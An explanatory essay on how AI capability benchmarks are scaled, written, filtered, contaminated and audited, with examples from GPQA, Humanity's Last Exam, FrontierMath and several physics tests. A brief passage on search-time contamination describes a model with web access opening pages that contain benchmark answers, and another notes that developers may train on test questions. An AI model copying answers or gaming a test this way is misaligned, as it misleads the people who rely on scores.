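| Model Q | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Model R | no score (predicted: 95%) | 50% | 3 |

Model P's 73% on the easy test corresponds to an ability of 1, and Model Q's 88% to an ability of 2. Model Q also took the hard test and scored 27%, the score the curve gives when a model's ability is one unit below the test's difficulty, so the hard test must have a difficulty of 3. Model R scored 50% on it, so its ability is also 3. Model R is therefore two units above Model P, although they took no test in common. The curve also predicts how each would score on the test it did not take.

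Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. A computer program adjusted all the estimates of ability, difficulty and discrimination together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. The researchers left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because those models would have been poorly connected to the rest.

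In their results, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Frontier models gained about 0.55 units per year in the data, which end in November 2025. The half-unit gap between the two models in the earlier example would therefore represent almost a year of progress, yet their scores on the easy questions differ by less than one percentage point.

Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI first adjusts scores for guessing, so that 25% on a four-option test counts as zero, and for known error rates in the benchmarks. When a model has several results on a benchmark, for instance at different levels of reasoning effort, the index uses the highest, so it measures ability rather than reliability.

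### Objections to a single scale

The scale's zero and units are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set them by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. GPT-5 scores 2.65 on this scale and 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses different units. It would be meaningless to call a model with twice the score "twice as capable" on either scale.

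Even with better units, the size of each gap depends on the assumed shape of the curve. On a test with α = 1, scores of 50%, 73% and 88% represent equal steps in ability only if the curve is logistic. Another S-shaped curve might fit the data about as well and make one step larger than the other. Changing the curve usually wouldn't change the order of the models, but it might undermine claims that progress has sped up or slowed down, because those claims compare the sizes of gaps.

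Ho and colleagues suggest two ways to interpret the units. The first is to compare a gap with a familiar one, such as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16, is about halfway between those two models. The second is to compare the ability estimates with models' time horizons, which measure how long people need for tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. Ability on their scale accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, and an increase of half a unit corresponded to tasks about six times as long. This links the scale to something other than benchmark scores, but it doesn't show that equal steps are equal improvements, since a task that takes people six times as long isn't necessarily six times as hard.

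A single overall score also doesn't show how a model's ability varies between fields. Claude models did better than their overall ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted on the coding test. The overall score could mislead someone choosing a model for either kind of work.

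Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model, but argue that it predicts most scores well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for an average of 81% of the variation. They also treat the exceptions as useful evidence of what each company optimizes for. This is a good defense of the scale for long-term comparisons, where the models range from Claude 2 to GPT-5, but a much weaker one for choosing among current leaders. The top ten models in the study were within about 0.2 units of each other. On a test with α = 1, that difference is worth at most five points, and a model's particular strengths can easily matter more.

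People design benchmarks around the models that already exist. Humanity's Last Exam includes only questions that certain models had failed, so Artificial Analysis discourages comparing those models directly with others on that exam. Similarly, if developers write many new reasoning tests just as companies release models trained to reason, an index that combines many tests may rise partly because more of its tests measure what the new models do well. The newest tests are also the hardest to place on the index's scale because few models do well on them, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates these tests' difficulty somewhat.

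Designers have to aim tests at current models to some extent because, as the curve shows, tests far above or below the models' level provide almost no information about them. Using 59 benchmarks limits the influence of any one of them, but not of a bias that many share. Epoch AI accepts that its index inherits most of the weaknesses of its benchmarks, and proposes adding tests that better reflect the complexity of real work. Until such tests are added, the index is better evidence of which models are generally ahead than of how fast the field is moving.

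### Four ways to keep tests hard

In May 2026, Epoch AI argued that the old way of building reasoning benchmarks no longer works. Those benchmarks used text-only tasks that were easy to grade and that human experts could do within several hours. Epoch AI proposed giving up at least one of these features, which leads to four kinds of test.

Adding images can make a test hard enough to separate the leading models without requiring specialist knowledge. Epoch AI's staff laid out and labeled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the instruction manual and asked in which step each part first appears. Top models scored around 40%, where a small difference in ability makes a large difference to the score. People seemed to need well under half an hour, although Epoch AI tried this only informally. The answers are still easy to check.

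Giving a model more text to read may not make a test hard enough. Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored 80% on GraphWalks, a test of working with very long inputs, where earlier models had scored below 40%. Epoch AI sees more promise in large software projects and in long series of strategy games, in which a player has to learn from one game to the next.

In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, a model receives a program's documentation and a working copy that it can run, but not the source code, and has to write a program that behaves identically. The originals range from tiny utilities to programs of roughly 100,000 lines, so the developers can raise the difficulty without inventing a new kind of task. Even so, they underestimated the models, which saturated many of the project's early tasks before its release. Models could recreate a 16,000-line program for formatting text, a task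 that Tom Adamczewski, MirrorCode's lead developer, guesses would take an engineer several weeks without AI.

Tests can include tasks whose answers are hard to grade. A legal argument or short story has no answer key, but professions already have ways of judging such work. Epoch AI suggests asking whether an AI system can publish a law review article, win a short-story contest or earn a best-paper award at a research conference. These judgments take longer and are less consistent than marking short answers.

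Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* collects mathematics problems that people have tried and failed to solve. A computer program can check the solutions, so grading is easy even though nobody knows the answers in advance. But a problem that no model solves can't show which model came closest. Each solution is therefore more valuable as a case study than as part of a percentage score.

Optimization problems can separate models even after they beat the best human result, because every improvement raises the score. AlgoTune, for example, measures how much a model can speed up numerical programs, so it doesn't need to be retired when models pass the human record.

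## Writing and checking expert questions

For a careful test, a specialist drafts each question with one answer that others can check. Another specialist tries to solve it without seeing the answer, and capable people from other fields try it with web access. The writer then revises the question, or the test's organizers reject it. GPQA used all of these steps. Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierScience skipped some, which affects how far a reader can trust their scores.

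### How GPQA's questions came about

Using non-specialists to save money tends to fail early, when source material is being collected. *SuperGPQA* (2025), a test covering 285 graduate disciplines, found that crowd workers couldn't collect good material. Experts kept judging the resulting questions too easy or unreliable, so the project let only experts collect material and asked them for screenshots of their sources. Some experts had also trusted answers from exercise websites, which can be wrong even when the site claims to have verified them.

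For GPQA, specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote questions with four options each. A second specialist in the same field answered each question without seeing the answer and commented on it, and the writer revised it once. Another specialist then answered the revised version. Finally, three skilled people from other fields tried the question with unrestricted web access. Each question took roughly two hours of paid time, and the collection cost about $120,000.

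If other specialists reach the writer's answer on their own, the question probably has an answer that the field accepts. Answering it probably takes specialist training if clever outsiders fail after a long search. When the specialists fail too, the question may be very hard or flawed, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the outsiders scored 34%, only nine points better than blind guessing, despite spending more than 30 minutes per question on average. The specialists scored 65%. In about a quarter of the cases where they disagreed with the writer, they later recognized that they had made a mistake, and counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74%. The remaining 26% includes both flawed questions and sound ones that a specialist got wrong.

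The Diamond set contains 198 questions that most of the outsiders got wrong. On each one, either both specialists agreed with the writer, or one did and the other had made a clear mistake. The 65% and 34% describe the larger collection, although Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* attaches them to Diamond. The checkers' scores on Diamond would mean little, because the researchers used those same answers to choose the questions.

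A later check suggests the process worked well. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) had 20 new experts, 17 of them with relevant PhDs, review the Diamond set, and marked seven questions as unreliable because these experts disagreed with the writers. For several of the seven, an original checker had already expressed doubt about the answer, so following up doubts as well as wrong answers would have been worthwhile.

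### What makes a question expert-level

One olympiad question that Wang and colleagues published for FrontierScience describes an experiment on human cells. Researchers treat the cells with camptothecin, a drug that blocks the enzyme topoisomerase I, and measure the RNA they make from one gene. The RNA is about 2,000 letters long, instead of the 2,300 expected from the gene's sequence. When the researchers also add the drug trichostatin A, most of the RNA has the expected length. The task is to name the process that mainly drives the difference in splicing, the step in which a cell cuts pieces out of its RNA.

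The answer is the speed at which RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies the gene, moves along the DNA. Cells splice RNA while the enzyme is still copying the gene, so its speed can affect which pieces remain in the RNA. Camptothecin slows the enzyme, while trichostatin A loosens the packing of the DNA and lets the enzyme move faster.

An outsider can look up both drugs in a few minutes but doesn't know that copying speed affects splicing, and so has no obvious reason to connect the drugs with the length of the RNA. Yet the answer is a short phrase that a grader can easily match with the key.

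Other expert questions require no reasoning and are hard only because the fact is obscure. One published question from Humanity's Last Exam is how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. A model can be much better at one kind of question than the other, so its overall score depends on the mix of the two.

Multiple choice can spoil an otherwise good question. In one example on the UK government's *GPQA* page, the test-taker must choose which of four energy gaps would let a physicist clearly distinguish two energy levels. A physicist would calculate the smallest sufficient gap from how long the two states last. But a wider gap is always easier to see, so if only one option is right, it must be the widest, and a good guesser can pick it without knowing any physics. Asking for the minimum gap as a number would have prevented this.

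### Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierScience

GPQA's method is hard to scale to thousands of questions in a hundred subjects. For Humanity's Last Exam, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI issued an open call instead. They offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship of the paper to anyone whose question they accepted. Contributors came from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries. Each question had to be original, hard to look up, and submitted with an answer and a detailed solution.

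Contributors first tested their draft questions on several leading models, and only questions that the models failed went on to human review. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports that more than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions. Reviewers with graduate degrees scored them and suggested improvements, which left about 6,000 candidates. The organizers and trained reviewers then approved 2,500 for the public exam and kept others private.

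These reviewers checked questions less thoroughly than GPQA's checkers. They could see the proposed answer, and they usually spent three to five minutes on a question. They didn't have to verify a solution if this would take more than five minutes, according to the exam's original paper (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The organizers tried to compensate with two rounds of audits before the release, which led to an estimate that experts would still dispute about 15% of the public answers. After the release, they offered rewards for reporting errors.

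Outsiders did not try the questions with web access either. The organizers looked for questions that a model answered correctly with a search tool and wrongly without one, and removed those that were easy to find online. The search models included GPT-4o mini. Today's agents search far better, so some questions that passed this check may now be answerable with a search.

FrontierScience is smaller and more closely supervised. Its olympiad problems come from 42 former medalists or national team coaches, who hold 108 medals between them. Its research problems come from 45 doctoral candidates, postdoctoral researchers and professors. At least one independent expert reviewed each olympiad problem, and at least two reviewed each research problem. If the writer and a reviewer couldn't agree, the team discarded the problem. The team chose the 160 published problems from more than 700.

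| | GPQA | Humanity's Last Exam | FrontierScience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists who checked each question | Two, without seeing the answer | One to three in the first round, with the answer in view | At least one (olympiad) or two (research), with the answer in view |
| Check against web search | Three outsiders | Models with search tools | Reviewers' judgment of originality |
| Filter against AI models | No | Yes | Yes |
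| Specialists' accuracy | 65% | Not measured | Not measured |
| Outsiders' accuracy | 34% | Not measured | Not measured |

Without human scores, it is unclear whether GPT-5.2's 25% on the FrontierScience research problems is above or far below what a typical scientist would score. Wang and colleagues left human testing for later and note that it may require specialists in each problem's narrow area. A single physicist would probably do badly on most of the physics problems. That makes "human expert level" hard to define on such a test, because a panel of narrow specialists would score far higher than any one of its members.

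### The bias from filtering against models

Discarding the questions that a model answers correctly is a cheap way to make a test hard, but it is unfair to that model. Suppose that models A and B each answer 500 of 1,000 draft questions correctly, and that 350 of those are the same questions:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| A wrong | 150 | 350 | 500 |

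The organizers use A as their filter and discard the 500 questions in the top row. On the 500 that remain, A scores 0% and B scores 150/500, or 30%. A reader who sees only the final test would conclude that B is much better, although the two scored the same on the drafts.

The size of the bias depends on how many questions both models answer correctly. If A and B had answered exactly the same questions correctly, B would also score 0%. If they had shared only 250 correct answers, B would still score 50%. Models usually answer many of the same questions correctly, so a filter makes a test harder for all of them, but hardest for the model used to filter it.

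A model used to filter out questions it can answer rarely scores zero on those that remain. It may solve a question on a second try that it failed on the first, or guess a multiple-choice answer correctly. This is how o1 scored 8.0% on Humanity's Last Exam despite being one of its filters. The organizers warn that small changes in scores near zero are weak evidence of progress.

#### What the filter means for later models

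The other models used to screen questions for Humanity's Last Exam were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plus o1-mini and o1-preview for questions without images. A question with a short written answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, since the correct answer might have been a lucky guess.

Early scores on the questions without images give mixed evidence about how much this mattered. DeepSeek R1, which wasn't used to filter questions, scored 8.5%, close to the 7.8% scored by o1, which was. Grok 2, also not a filter, scored 3.2%, in the same range as three of the models that were. But o3-mini, which wasn't a filter either, scored 13.4% overall, and 18.6% in mathematics against o1's 7.4%. It may have been better at mathematics, or o1 may have scored lower because the problems it could solve had been removed,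 and the scores aren't enough to tell which.

The same problem affects the jump from o1's 8.0% to GPT-5's 25.3%. Some of the jump is progress, but some may have occurred because nobody removed the questions GPT-5 could answer. Comparisons among later models are fairer because none of them was used to filter the questions. Some bias could remain if later models share their predecessors' strengths and weaknesses. It would hurt OpenAI's later models most, because four of the six models used to filter text questions were OpenAI's.

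Filtering also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly appears to fail it. Suppose 20 of 1,000 drafts have wrong keys and the models solve 800 of the other 980. The filter keeps 180 sound questions and all 20 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 2% to 10%. Contributors who hope for a prize also have little reason to doubt a question that every model fails.

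Organizers can avoid much of the bias by filtering with people, as GPQA did, or with models they don't intend to rank. If they must filter with the models under comparison, they can set aside a random sample of drafts before testing any model on them. If one model's score falls much more than the others' between the sample and the finished test, the filter has put that model at a disadvantage.

### Contamination

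Once a question has been published, models may be trained on it before they are tested. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes how this happens. Developers collect training data from the web, and that data may include the test's files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. Examples used in later stages of training may also include questions similar to those in the test, and some developers may deliberately include a test to raise their scores. Deleting exact copies doesn't solve the problem, because paraphrases and translations that preserve a question's structure can remain in the data.

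*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found direct evidence of leaks. Some base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. A research group that builds on such a model starts with the leaked material already in it, even if the group handles its own data carefully.

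*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that hard questions by specialists are less likely to leak than easy ones, because fewer copies circulate. This is plausible while the questions stay within a small group, but it is a weak argument for Humanity's Last Exam, whose organizers put all 2,500 public questions online. They list GPT-5 and other later models separately because the developers of those models had access to the questions. GPT-5's gain over o1 could therefore reflect exposure to the questions as well as progress and the filter.

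A model with web access can also find the answers during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of contamination. The search results may include web addresses that reveal the benchmark's name or the question's number, the model may open a page that discusses the question, or it may open a page that contains the answer. In the last case, the test measures only whether the model can copy the answer. Testers can switch off web access, or they can block pages known to contain benchmark material and read the search logs afterward.

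#### Private, fresh and rewritten questions

Keeping questions private is the most direct remedy. Humanity's Last Exam has a private set, and Wang and colleagues held back more than 500 problems. If a model does much better on the public questions than on private ones of the same difficulty, it has probably seen the public ones. But outsiders can't check private questions for errors. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's mostly private set of hard mathematics problems. It had been in use for over a year when a June 2026 revision dealt with errors in 42% of its problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Private questions also don't stay completely private, because a tester who runs a company's model normally sends the questions to that company's servers.

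Organizers can instead keep writing new questions. In June 2026, mathematicians tested models on First Proof, a set of ten previously unseen problems, and the best model solved six, as Castelvecchi reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (2026). But *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) cautions that recent publication alone doesn't make a test clean. Older work may already contain the answer to a new question. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem from the hardest part of FrontierMath that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work. The mathematician who wrote the problem didn't know the paper existed.

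Testers can change the numbers, names or wording of a published question so that a memorized answer no longer fits, which takes less work than writing a new one. *VeRA* (2026) turned the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond into 871 variants this way. Sixteen models averaged 79.27% on the originals and 79.42% on the variants, so there was no general sign that they had merely memorized the wording. Individual scores changed a little, with GPT-5.1 losing about two points and Kimi K2 Thinking gaining three and a half.

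This result is less reassuring than it looks. The answers to the variants were validated by language models rather than by a program or a panel of scientists, so the researchers don't use the result as a test of familiarity. A model that had learned the underlying fact from a leaked question could also answer a reworded version. Rewriting works better for mathematics, where a program can compute the new answer.

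### When a developer pays for the test

Expert questions cost so much that AI companies often pay for them. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, and in December OpenAI announced a record score on it for its o3 model. OpenAI had funded the benchmark, but under their agreement Epoch AI couldn't disclose this publicly without permission, which it received shortly before the o3 announcement. A LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, objected that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems still didn't know about the funding, and that most people had assumed the questions and answers would stay entirely private.

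Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and their solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with other companies. Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have told contributors more. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before testing the model on the held-back problems.

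OpenAI verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Even if it kept to the agreement, access could give it an advantage over competitors that had none. A company that can run a test privately can choose the version of a model that does best on it, much as Meta could with its 27 private versions on Arena. The company can also see which kinds of mathematics need more training data.

Results from GPT-5.4 Pro show how far a held-back set can settle the matter. Epoch AI divides FrontierMath into Tiers 1–3 and a harder Tier 4:

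| | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions. If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, we would expect the model to do better in the left column of both rows, so the figures give no good reason to suspect cheating. But they don't rule out a smaller benefit, because with only 53 held-back problems in Tiers 1–3, the usual margin of error on the ten-point gap is about 15 points in each direction. OpenAI also has the text of those 53 problems, so the comparison can't reveal any advantage from knowing the questions alone. Tier 4 is the cleaner test, because OpenAI has neither the text nor the solutions of the 20 held-back problems, but 20 problems are very few.

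OpenAI wrote the FrontierScience test itself. It removed questions that its own models answered correctly, which favors competitors' models, but it also chose the subjects, the pass mark and when to publish. GPT-5.2 scored highest on the 100 olympiad problems with 77%, one point ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. A lead that small would be weak evidence that GPT-5.2 is better, no matter who wrote the problems.

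A developer's test can still have value, and someone has to pay for a test to be written. Anyone who cites a score should find out who owns the questions, which companies can see the questions and answers, and who ran the models. The most useful arrangement is a held-back set of questions that no developer has seen, large enough to reveal a meaningful gap in scores.

### What short answers leave out

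These questions are written in a form that a computer can mark. For FrontierMath, a model submits a small program that produces a number or another mathematical object, and a computer compares that output with the answer key. A marker's mood and the model's prose style and confidence therefore don't affect the score. Testers can repeat the test hundreds of times at little cost, and two testers who use the same key and settings should get nearly the same result.

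When only the final answer is graded, a model can get credit without a correct argument. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* suggests that this is the main reason o3's score looked so much better than the author's experience with OpenAI's models. Mathematicians spend much of their time on proofs, and a model can sometimes reach the right number by computing small cases and guessing the pattern. The organizers of Humanity's Last Exam also saw models give right answers for bad reasons, and they encouraged question writers to revise those questions, for instance by adding more answer options.

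Marking the argument itself takes more effort and leaves more room for doubt. The First Proof judges met at Harvard for two days to review the proofs. They accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to repair. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that some proofs were borderline, which left the final scores slightly uncertain.

Short answers also affect which subjects a test covers. Mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, partly because the organizers wanted to emphasize it, while the humanities and social sciences together make up 9%. Wang and colleagues included less biology than physics or chemistry in their olympiad set because biology questions that end in a number or a formula are harder to write. Even Epoch AI's collection of unsolved problems leaves out many that mathematicians care about, because a computer must be able to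 check each solution (*About FrontierMath*).

The largest omission from these tests is the work that comes before a question exists. Humanity's Last Exam instructed its reviewers to reject requests to explain why something happens or to propose a theory, as well as questions without a known or obtainable answer. Scientists spend much of their careers on such questions. They decide which problem is worth a year of work, notice that an instrument is giving bad readings, and change their plans when an experiment fails. In the splicing question, someone else had already chosen the drugs, run the experiment and concluded that the missing 300 letters were worth explaining.

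## Wrong answer keys and faulty grading

Even a short answer that a computer can mark may get the wrong mark. When a test counts a model's answer as wrong, the model may have made a mistake, the grader may have rejected a correct answer, or the question or answer key may be defective. Only the model's mistakes are evidence against its ability, but a benchmark score doesn't separate them from grading errors and defective questions or keys.

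*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a grading error in PHYBench, a physics test. Three identical balls touch one another on a smooth surface with a rope around them, and a fourth ball rests on top. The task is to find the tension in the rope if each ball has weight P. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), while the key has √6P/18. These are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the model's fraction by √6 gives the key's. PHYBench's grading program, which compares how two expressions are written, gave the model no points.

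One research-level problem in CritPt was ambiguous. It asked for the lowest energy of the Kitaev honeycomb model, a grid of tiny magnets that interact with their neighbors at a strength of 1. Physicists describe such magnets with either Pauli matrices or spin operators, which are half as large. Each interaction multiplies two of them together, so the choice changes the energy by a factor of four. The question didn't specify which to use, so an AI model could calculate the energy correctly and still be marked wrong. An expert fixed the question by writing out the formula for the energy.

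Some answer keys are wrong. A physics question in Humanity's Last Exam asks for a ratio that can't be negative, but its key was −√2. The question's writer made an arithmetic error in the last step, and the right answer is 2 − √2.

Models also make real mistakes on sound questions. On another problem from the exam, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly worked out three numbers, 48, 16 and 128, on all four attempts. The question asked for their sum, but each time the model gave the sum of 1/48, 1/16 and 1/128.

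### The physics audit

Ansari and colleagues wanted to know why frontier models scored so badly on physics tests when physicists were reporting good results from using them in their own work. Most of the reviewers were faculty and graduate researchers at Yale. Jump Trading Group contributed researchers and money.

They examined only the questions without images from six tests. PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics consist of exercises from existing sources, up to the level of physics olympiads. Experts wrote new questions for CritPt, CMT-Benchmark (on the theory of solids and liquids) and the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE-Physics).

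On four of the tests, the reviewers saved time by checking only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. The model had up to five attempts at each question in HLE-Physics and PHYBench, and one attempt at each in PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, specialists checked questions whether or not the model had passed them, but they had the expertise for only 56 of CritPt's 70 problems.

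| Test | Questions reviewed | Defective question or key | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 failures out of 202 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 failures out of 100 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 failures out of 100 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 failures out of 100 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CMT-Benchmark | all 50 | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 56 out of 70 | 21 | unknown | 5 |
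| Total | | 194 | 95 | 19 |

Of the 308 errors, 63% were defects in the questions or keys, 31% were grader errors and only 6% were the model's own. The model had passed some of the 51 defective questions in CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, so the total isn't a count of wrong marks. The four tests where reviewers looked only at failures give a clearer breakdown. Of those 250 failures, 143 came from defective questions or keys, 95 from the grader and 12 from the model.

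The reviewers dropped the defective questions from those four tests. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, they repaired 48 questions and dropped three. They then retested the models, using an AI model as the grader. The table gives mean@4 in percent before and after the corrections. The earlier CritPt scores are instead Artificial Analysis' averages over five attempts.

| Test | Questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
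|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5 → 90.2 | 39.5 → 87.6 | 46.5 → 89.9 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0 → 94.6 | 7.5 → 84.8 | 11.3 → 87.8 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0 → 92.1 | 78.3 → 87.8 | 86.5 → 90.9 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3 → 78.7 | 47.0 → 75.7 | 41.0 → 64.9 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0 → 87.2 | 53.5 → 85.2 | 50.5 → 78.1 |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3 → 87.5 | 28.6 → 78.2 | 17.7 → 54.6 |

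The corrections also changed how the models compare. On CritPt, GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro grew from about 15 points to 33, although Gemini was the only one of the three models that worked without tools. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6 Sol went from last to first. Its 0.3-point lead over Gemini on 87 questions is too small to show that it is better, but the errors had caused its earlier 20-point deficit.

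### How errors change a gap

Suppose that a share w of a test's answer keys is wrong, that the wrong keys fall on random questions, and that the grader rejects correct answers to all of them. A model that can answer 60% of the questions then scores only 60% × (1 − w). The gap between two models shrinks by the same factor:

observed gap = true gap × (1 − w)

If a fraction w of the answer keys are wrong, a true gap of 10 points appears as 10(1 − w) points, which is 8 points when w is one fifth and 5 points when w is one half.

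For CritPt, it is a reasonable first approximation to assume that the errors lowered all three models' scores by the same proportion, since their original scores were all between 32% and 37% of their corrected scores. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6 Sol's original score was only 29% of its corrected score, compared with 52% for Gemini. The grading program apparently misgraded GPT-5.6 Sol's answers more often because of how the model writes formulas. Errors that affect one model more than another can reverse a ranking.

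A more general version of the formula allows for this:

observed gap = (1 − w) × gap on sound questions + w × gap on faulty questions

The simple version assumes that both models score equally on faulty questions. That assumption fails if one model is better at guessing what the question writer meant, or has learned the faulty key from leaked data.

### How far to trust the audit

Choosing which questions to review based on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures could favor that model. Suppose a test has 80 sound questions and 20 ambiguous ones. Models A and B each answer 72 of the sound questions correctly and guess the intended meaning of 10 ambiguous ones, so both score 82%. Reviewers then check only A's failures and drop the 10 ambiguous questions it got wrong. A got all 10 of the remaining ambiguous questions right, but B got only 5 right, assuming its guesses were independent of A's. The corrected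 scores are 82 out of 90 (91%) for A and 77 out of 90 (86%) for B.

The HLE-Physics figures are consistent with such a bias. On an average attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol had about four fewer right answers on the 116 remaining questions than on the original 202. Fable 5 and Gemini each had about seven fewer, so dropping the 86 questions seems to have removed more of their right answers. The difference of three questions is nearly as large as GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Fable 5 after the correction. It could also be due to chance, because the models answered the questions again.

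GPT-5.6 Sol's score on HLE-Physics rose 31 points because the test had fewer questions, not because the model gave more right answers. The correction is fair if the reviewers were right about the 86 questions. On PHYBench, the number of right answers per attempt rose from about 27 to 79 because the new grader recognized answers that the old one had rejected.

Nobody checked the 104 HLE-Physics questions that GPT-5.6 Sol passed, and some of them are probably faulty. On CMT-Benchmark, reviewers checked all 50 questions and found 30 defective. The model failed only about 20 questions on an average attempt, so it must have passed at least about ten defective ones.

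The repairs explain little of the rise in GPT-5.6 Sol's CritPt score from 32.3% to 87.5%. Before any repairs, Ansari and colleagues measured 82.6% on the 56 problems they reviewed. Leaving out the other 14 would have raised the original score to 40% at most, if Artificial Analysis had marked all 14 wrong. At least 42 points must therefore come from different answer keys, a different grader or a different way of running the model. The official CritPt solutions are secret, so the reviewers derived their own, with one reviewer per problem.

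Reviewers could use AI tools. For the four tests where questions were picked for review because the model had failed them, physics PhD students also saw the model's answer and a preliminary review written by AI. This could have pulled their judgments toward the model's. Two students reviewed 196 of the 250 failures and agreed on 71%, and a third review settled the rest. Most disagreements were about whether the question or the grader was at fault. They disagreed about whether the model was at fault in only 22 of the 196 cases.

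Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that scores from before and after the audit aren't always comparable, because they come from different questions. They reply that the model had often found the correct answer where the key was wrong, so they weren't simply dropping questions that were too hard for it. They also say they limited their repairs to fixing wrong solutions and adding assumptions needed for a unique answer. Their response is a good defense of their main conclusion, that the original scores greatly understated what models can do on well-posed problems. It is a weaker defense of the corrected rankings, because it doesn't address the faults that remain in questions GPT-5.6 Sol passed.

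Other evidence supports the main conclusion. Ansari and colleagues note that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 88.4% on CritPt after the company had experts correct 31 of the problem statements. Sous (2026), who co-wrote the audit, reports in *Is Physics Dead?* that the newer GPT-6 Astra did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the published version of CritPt. Yet GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished research-level physics problems, at an average cost of under $3 per problem, according to Tabarrok (2026) in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*. TheoPhysEval may be easier than CritPt, but a typical problem would still take a world expert up to about a day. Because Astra did so well on new problems, its CritPt score probably reflects the benchmark's noise ceiling rather than the limit of its own ability.

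If a new model only matches its predecessor's score, and that score is well below 100%, the test may be at fault. Hu and Deng (2026), in *SciCode-Verified*, found this pattern in SciCode, a scientific programming test on which the best models had stalled at around 60% of the subproblems. After they corrected every defect they could confirm, twelve models' scores rose from 45–60% to 84–98%.

### Humanity's Last Exam

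The best-known dispute over an answer key began in July 2025, when the research organization FutureHouse audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. FutureHouse checked the 321 questions without images using independent experts and its own AI agent for searching scientific papers. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* attributes the errors to the exam's quick review of its questions. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

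The exam's organizers then ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions. In their revised paper, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in those subjects, slightly above the 15% for the whole exam. They also note that the figure depends on how many experts must object before an answer is rejected. If one is enough, it rises to 25%, much closer to FutureHouse's estimate.

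Neither side has a perfect measure of wrong keys. A lone dissenter may be mistaken, and published papers can be wrong or leave out an assumption in the question. But by the simple formula, even the organizers' lower error rate of 18% would shrink a true gap of 10 points to 8.2, and a rate of 29% would shrink it to 7.1. At 29%, a test would also need about 740 questions per model, instead of 380, to detect a difference between models that can answer 50% and 60% of the questions.

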